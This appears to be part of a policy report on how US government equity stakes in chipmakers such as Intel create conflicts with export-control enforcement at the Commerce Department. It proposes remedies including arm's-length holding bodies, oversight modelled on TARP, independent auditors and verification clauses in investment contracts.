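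The US commerce secretary oversees both the Intel shares and BIS, contrary to what the OECD recommends. The simplest remedy would be to move the shares to the Treasury, which held the government's stock in General Motors. Commerce would then have no investment of its own to protect. But the Treasury is also involved in chip controls, since BIS credits it with helping to write the remote-access rule of November 2026.

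The guidelines are not binding, and they apply only to companies that a state controls. They therefore don't cover Intel, and they cover a company in which the state holds a golden share only if the share's vetoes amount to control. This is a serious gap, because a government may want to protect its investment in a company it doesn't control.

The OECD would also limit how a government uses its shares to pursue policy. If a company has other shareholders, the state should generally tell the board what it expects, as any large investor would, rather than give orders. The state should make its policy goals public. A government that wanted a company to adopt location verification would have to publish that expectation, and outsiders could check whether the company had met it.

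### Holding bodies at arm's length

A government can go further and have a separate organization manage its shares on ministers' behalf. In Britain, UK Government Investments (UKGI), a company owned by the Treasury, employs specialists who act for departments as shareholders. One of its predecessors managed the state's shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland after the 2008 crisis. In February 2013, when the state owned about four-fifths of the bank, the British financial regulator fined it £87.5 million for its part in rigging interest rates. The same regulator had fined Barclays £59.5 million and UBS £160 million in similar cases, and the British state owned no shares in either. Each bank's misconduct was different, so the figures don't prove that the regulator was impartial, but the state's stake did not prevent a substantial fine.

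Singapore uses a holding company, Temasek, which the finance minister owns on the state's behalf. Temasek's own board and managers decide what to buy and sell. It once owned a chipmaker, Chartered Semiconductor, which it agreed to sell to Abu Dhabi in 2009 and which became part of GlobalFoundries. Temasek is also the largest shareholder in the bank DBS, which Singapore's central bank barred from buying new businesses for six months in 2023 after repeated failures of its digital services.

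These bodies protect a regulator from a minister who has to defend an investment, but they don't ensure that the owner notices wrongdoing. UKGI had a director on the board of the state-owned Post Office while the company was still defending the convictions of hundreds of branch managers, which rested on evidence from faulty accounting software. A specialist shareholder in a chip company could also miss smuggling.

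In 2009 the United States put a stake of nearly 80 percent in the insurer AIG into a trust, and three independent trustees voted the shares. Congress could create a similar trust for the Intel stake and forbid its trustees to discuss export cases with the Commerce Department.

However, a trust would not hide what the shares were worth, and the president would still supervise BIS and could still take credit for the investment. A trust would also not affect the revenue share on Nvidia's sales to China, because that arrangement involves no stock to transfer. The OECD warns that holding companies may not work where politicians can interfere in their management. Mubadala, for example, is legally a separate investment company, but its chairman is the UAE's vice-president.

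### Passive votes and information barriers

Passive voting rules, such as Commerce's promise to vote with Intel's board on most matters, restrict what the government can do as a shareholder. They make it harder for an official to use the shares to choose a chief executive or save a factory in a swing state, and CSIS thinks that such terms ease some critics' fears of undue government influence. But the rules don't restrict BIS, which could still drop a case to protect the share price.

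An information barrier restricts what the owner knows, and Commerce would need one that works in both directions. BIS may learn that Intel faces an investigation before other investors do. If Commerce then sold Intel shares, buyers could reasonably suspect it of using this knowledge. BIS also receives licence applications from Nvidia and AMD that may name their customers and planned sales, which would be valuable to anyone managing a stake in a competitor. Banks handle similar conflicts by separating their advisers from their traders and recording who has seen what. Commerce could do the same, but the barrier would be weak if the secretary, who oversees both offices, could ask each for a briefing.

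The OECD says the state should get only the information its shareholding entitles it to, and wants strict limits on what officials pass on from board discussions. This protects other investors but removes much of the advantage that state ownership is supposed to bring. A director who can't tell the export authority about a suspicious customer can't provide early warning, and a shareholder that must support the board can't replace directors who ignored the problem.

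A one-way rule would preserve some of the advantage. The state's director could report a suspected export violation to the regulator, but the regulator would not tell the director what it did next. The company would have to agree to this when the state invested, so that reporting would not breach the director's duty of confidentiality. Managers might share less with the director as a result. The rule would also be useless for Intel, where the government has no director.

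### Oversight of the 2008 rescues

The government has managed a large portfolio of shares before, under much closer supervision. In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program, a $700 billion fund that rescued banks and carmakers, and gave it a special inspector general (SIGTARP). According to SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the Congress*, its staff met the programme's head, compliance chief and lawyers every week, and planned to move into the same building. Its mission included enforcement against people inside or outside government who wasted, stole or abused the money, according to SIGTARP's *Quarterly Report to Congress* (2010).

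Congress also set up an oversight panel and relied on audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. In one audit, GAO found that the largest recipients under the main bank programme had made about $260 billion of new loans a month in early 2009, but it cautioned against attributing this lending to the rescue. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* later set out the costs and repayments of 23 rescue programmes. By then, only about $0.1 billion remained invested in two programmes under the 2008 fund.

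Such an account of the newer stakes would be hard to produce. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, *Fortune*, 2026) attributes 17 of the roughly 30 deals to Commerce, seven to Defense, six to the Development Finance Corporation and two to Energy. These add up to 32, perhaps because some deals involve two agencies. By September the total had reached 31 companies and about $27.7 billion (Scott, *Trump's $27.7 Billion Government Equity Stakes Draw Unexpected Interest From Progressive Democrats*, 2026).

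| | Rescues from 2008 | Stakes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | One act of Congress | Several laws; only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority to own shares |
| Special inspector general | Yes, with quarterly reports | No |
| Oversight panel in Congress | Yes | No |
| Regular GAO audits | Yes | No; members of Congress have requested a review of mining stakes |
| Public record | Official accounts of costs and repayments | No single official register; the Council on Foreign Relations keeps the fullest list |

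The lack of a register is partly an accounting problem. Roytburg explains that federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as money spent and have little means of recording returns. As a result, no budget document showed the Intel stake's rise from $8.9 billion to $42 billion in July. Some holdings are also hard to find because the companies, such as xLight, are private and file nothing with the securities regulator.

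The older system had faults too. In 2009 the special inspector general complained that taxpayers were not being told what companies did with the money. The system was also designed mainly to protect that money, so copying it would not necessarily reveal lenient export enforcement. An inspector would need BIS's case files as well as the investment accounts. The inspector could then compare how long BIS took over cases involving companies with and without government shareholders, and why it closed them.

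### Bills and audits in 2026

Congress has started to write rules for government stakes in companies, but mostly not for stakes in chip companies. *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Congress had told the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital that the office lacked the legal authority to seek shares in private companies. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would give it that authority. *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the account for these investments would initially be limited to $250 million and to critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

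The bill's safeguards would still be a useful model for Commerce. Defense One's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that the defence secretary would have to review conflicts of interest before paying for shares, and certify that the Pentagon had no board seats or voting control. According to DeHaven's *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (2026), the office would have to brief Congress on a preliminary deal of $50 million or more, then wait 30 business days before making it binding. If a similar rule had covered Commerce and the wait had started on 22 August 2025, Commerce could not have completed the Intel deal until early October. Congress would have had time to ask why Intel's inspection and export-compliance terms were being dropped.

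DeHaven, who opposes government stakes, objects that such procedures make a bad policy permanent. He also points out that the bill focuses more on foreign influence than on investors with political connections at home. An amendment by Senator Warren would partly address this by barring the office from investing in companies in which certain senior officials have a significant interest. Neither the bill nor the amendment would apply to Commerce's holdings.

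Other proposals would cover more agencies. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the Defense Production Act of 1950 and set a framework for federal stakes in companies. DeHaven says the bill would keep the government's total holding in a company below 15 percent and require it to sell when commercially feasible. The government's 8.6 percent stake in Intel would fall under that limit, so a size limit like this one would do little about the conflict at Commerce.

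The INVEST Act, a Senate bill, would instead end the government's financial interest as a shareholder. Agencies would have to sell their shares, warrants and golden shares within eight years, according to PolicyRisk's *INVEST Act*. But officials would want a high price, which could make a damaging export case even less welcome shortly before a sale. The investments the bill lists do not include a share of sales revenue, so the government would probably keep taking its cut of Nvidia's Chinese sales.

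A coalition from across the political spectrum asked Congress in November to drop the Pentagon's new powers from the defence bill. Its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), argues that Congress would struggle to tell whether a budget request met a military need or protected an earlier investment. Officials reviewing a BIS decision about Intel would have the same difficulty.

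The closest thing to an audit of this conflict is a request two senior Democrats made in August for GAO to examine how agencies manage their roles as both investors in mining companies and regulators of the federal land those companies use. In their letter, they ask what safeguards exist and whether officials follow them (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026). S&P Global (2026) describes the request as the latest of several Democratic inquiries into mining deals. Nearly the same questions apply to Commerce and Intel, but there appears to be no comparable GAO audit of the chip stakes.

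### Independent verifiers

Instead of changing who manages its shares, as the safeguards above do, a government could change who checks compliance with the chip controls. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could accredit outside auditors to inspect data centres, follow sales documents and review exporters' checks on customers. No such system exists yet. They propose it mainly because BIS has too few staff, but outside auditing would also keep the government's investment managers away from the audit results.

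It could work as follows:

1. BIS publishes a standard for each kind of check and accredits auditors who can meet it.
2. A computer assigns an auditor to each company at random, and the company pays its fee into a common fund.
3. The auditor inspects a sample of chips or analyses the timed replies, without knowing how the government's investment is doing.
4. The auditor sends the results to BIS's enforcement staff and to an inspector general at the same time. The office that manages the shares learns of a violation only when the public does.

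The second step matters because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to please it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories cut their pollution.

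BIS would also need to recheck some audits. Let *b* be what an auditor gains from passing a bad site, *L* what it loses if BIS finds out, and *p* the chance of a recheck that reveals the truth. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *L* > *b*

If an auditor could gain $200,000 from a false report but would lose $4 million in future fees if caught, BIS would have to recheck more than 5 percent of reports to deter false reporting. Auditors also need protection from other people's fraud. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant in the alleged Supermicro scheme posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors receive in advance the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany them.

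An audit can also strengthen the legal case against a careless exporter. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for a reseller's diversion unless they knew it was planned, but BIS guidance requires exporters to investigate warning signs and forbids deliberate ignorance. A company that had received an auditor's report of missing chips could hardly claim that it had seen no warning.

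A public technical body, rather than private auditors, could run the landmark servers. NIST, the government's standards agency, has the right expertise but belongs to Commerce. A national laboratory under the Energy Department would be further removed from Commerce, as long as Energy did not buy shares in chip companies itself.

Independent checks would make it harder for a government to overlook missing chips. But BIS would still decide how to respond, and the worst allegations about Commerce concern such decisions. Also sending the result of each check to an inspector general would at least create a second record of what BIS knew and when.

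### Verification duties in the investment contract

A government could also require verification as a condition of buying shares. Intel's 2024 grant agreement came close to this. A clause for a company that designs AI chips could contain these terms:

| Part | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Covered products | All AI chips that the company designs for data centres and that fall under the advanced-chip export controls, and any computers it sells that contain them |
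| Deadline | Twelve months after signing, every covered chip that the company exports can send a signed reply to a timed test. The company offers an update for older chips that can support it |
| Reporting channel | The company reports any chip that has failed its checks for 30 days to BIS's enforcement staff and the auditor within five business days. It does not report to the office that manages the shares |
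| Independent audit | Every year, an accredited auditor that the company did not choose tests a random sample of chips and compares production, sales and location records |
| Remedy | The company has 60 days to correct a failure. After that, any remaining government payments stop automatically, and the Justice Department can ask a court to order compliance |
| Changes | The government publishes any waiver or amendment and sends it to Congress 30 business days before it takes effect |

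The remedy is automatic so that no official has to choose between enforcing the clause and protecting the investment. It works best while the government still owes the company money. After the last payment, the court order matters more, because it still makes the company do the work. The final term is included because Commerce deleted Intel's earlier obligations so quickly.

A foundry would need a different clause, which could require it to count the AI chips it makes and give each one a verifiable identity. Japan could add this clause to the terms of its next investment in Rapidus, before the company begins mass production.

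A contract binds only the company that signs it. Customers who disliked tracking could buy from a competitor, and the state-backed company would lose sales. The clause would also not cover Nvidia, which has no government shareholder to impose it.

### One law for every company

A law would achieve most of this better than the draft contract clause. The Chip Security Act would apply the same requirements to Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and a company that broke them would face the penalties for an export violation rather than a contract dispute. Equal rules would also follow the OECD's advice that state companies and their competitors should face the same regulation. The clause would be no faster, because the bill would also require the first checks within a year.

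A contract could still be useful for trying out features that Congress is not ready to require of every chipmaker. For example, Intel could test a tamper-resistant usage meter on its own AI chips, or measure how often chips in the correct location fail a timed location test.

Even with a law, Commerce would have a conflict of interest, because it would write the rules, enforce them and have the power to waive them while owning part of Intel. Congress could give the decision on waivers to a department that owns no shares in chip companies.
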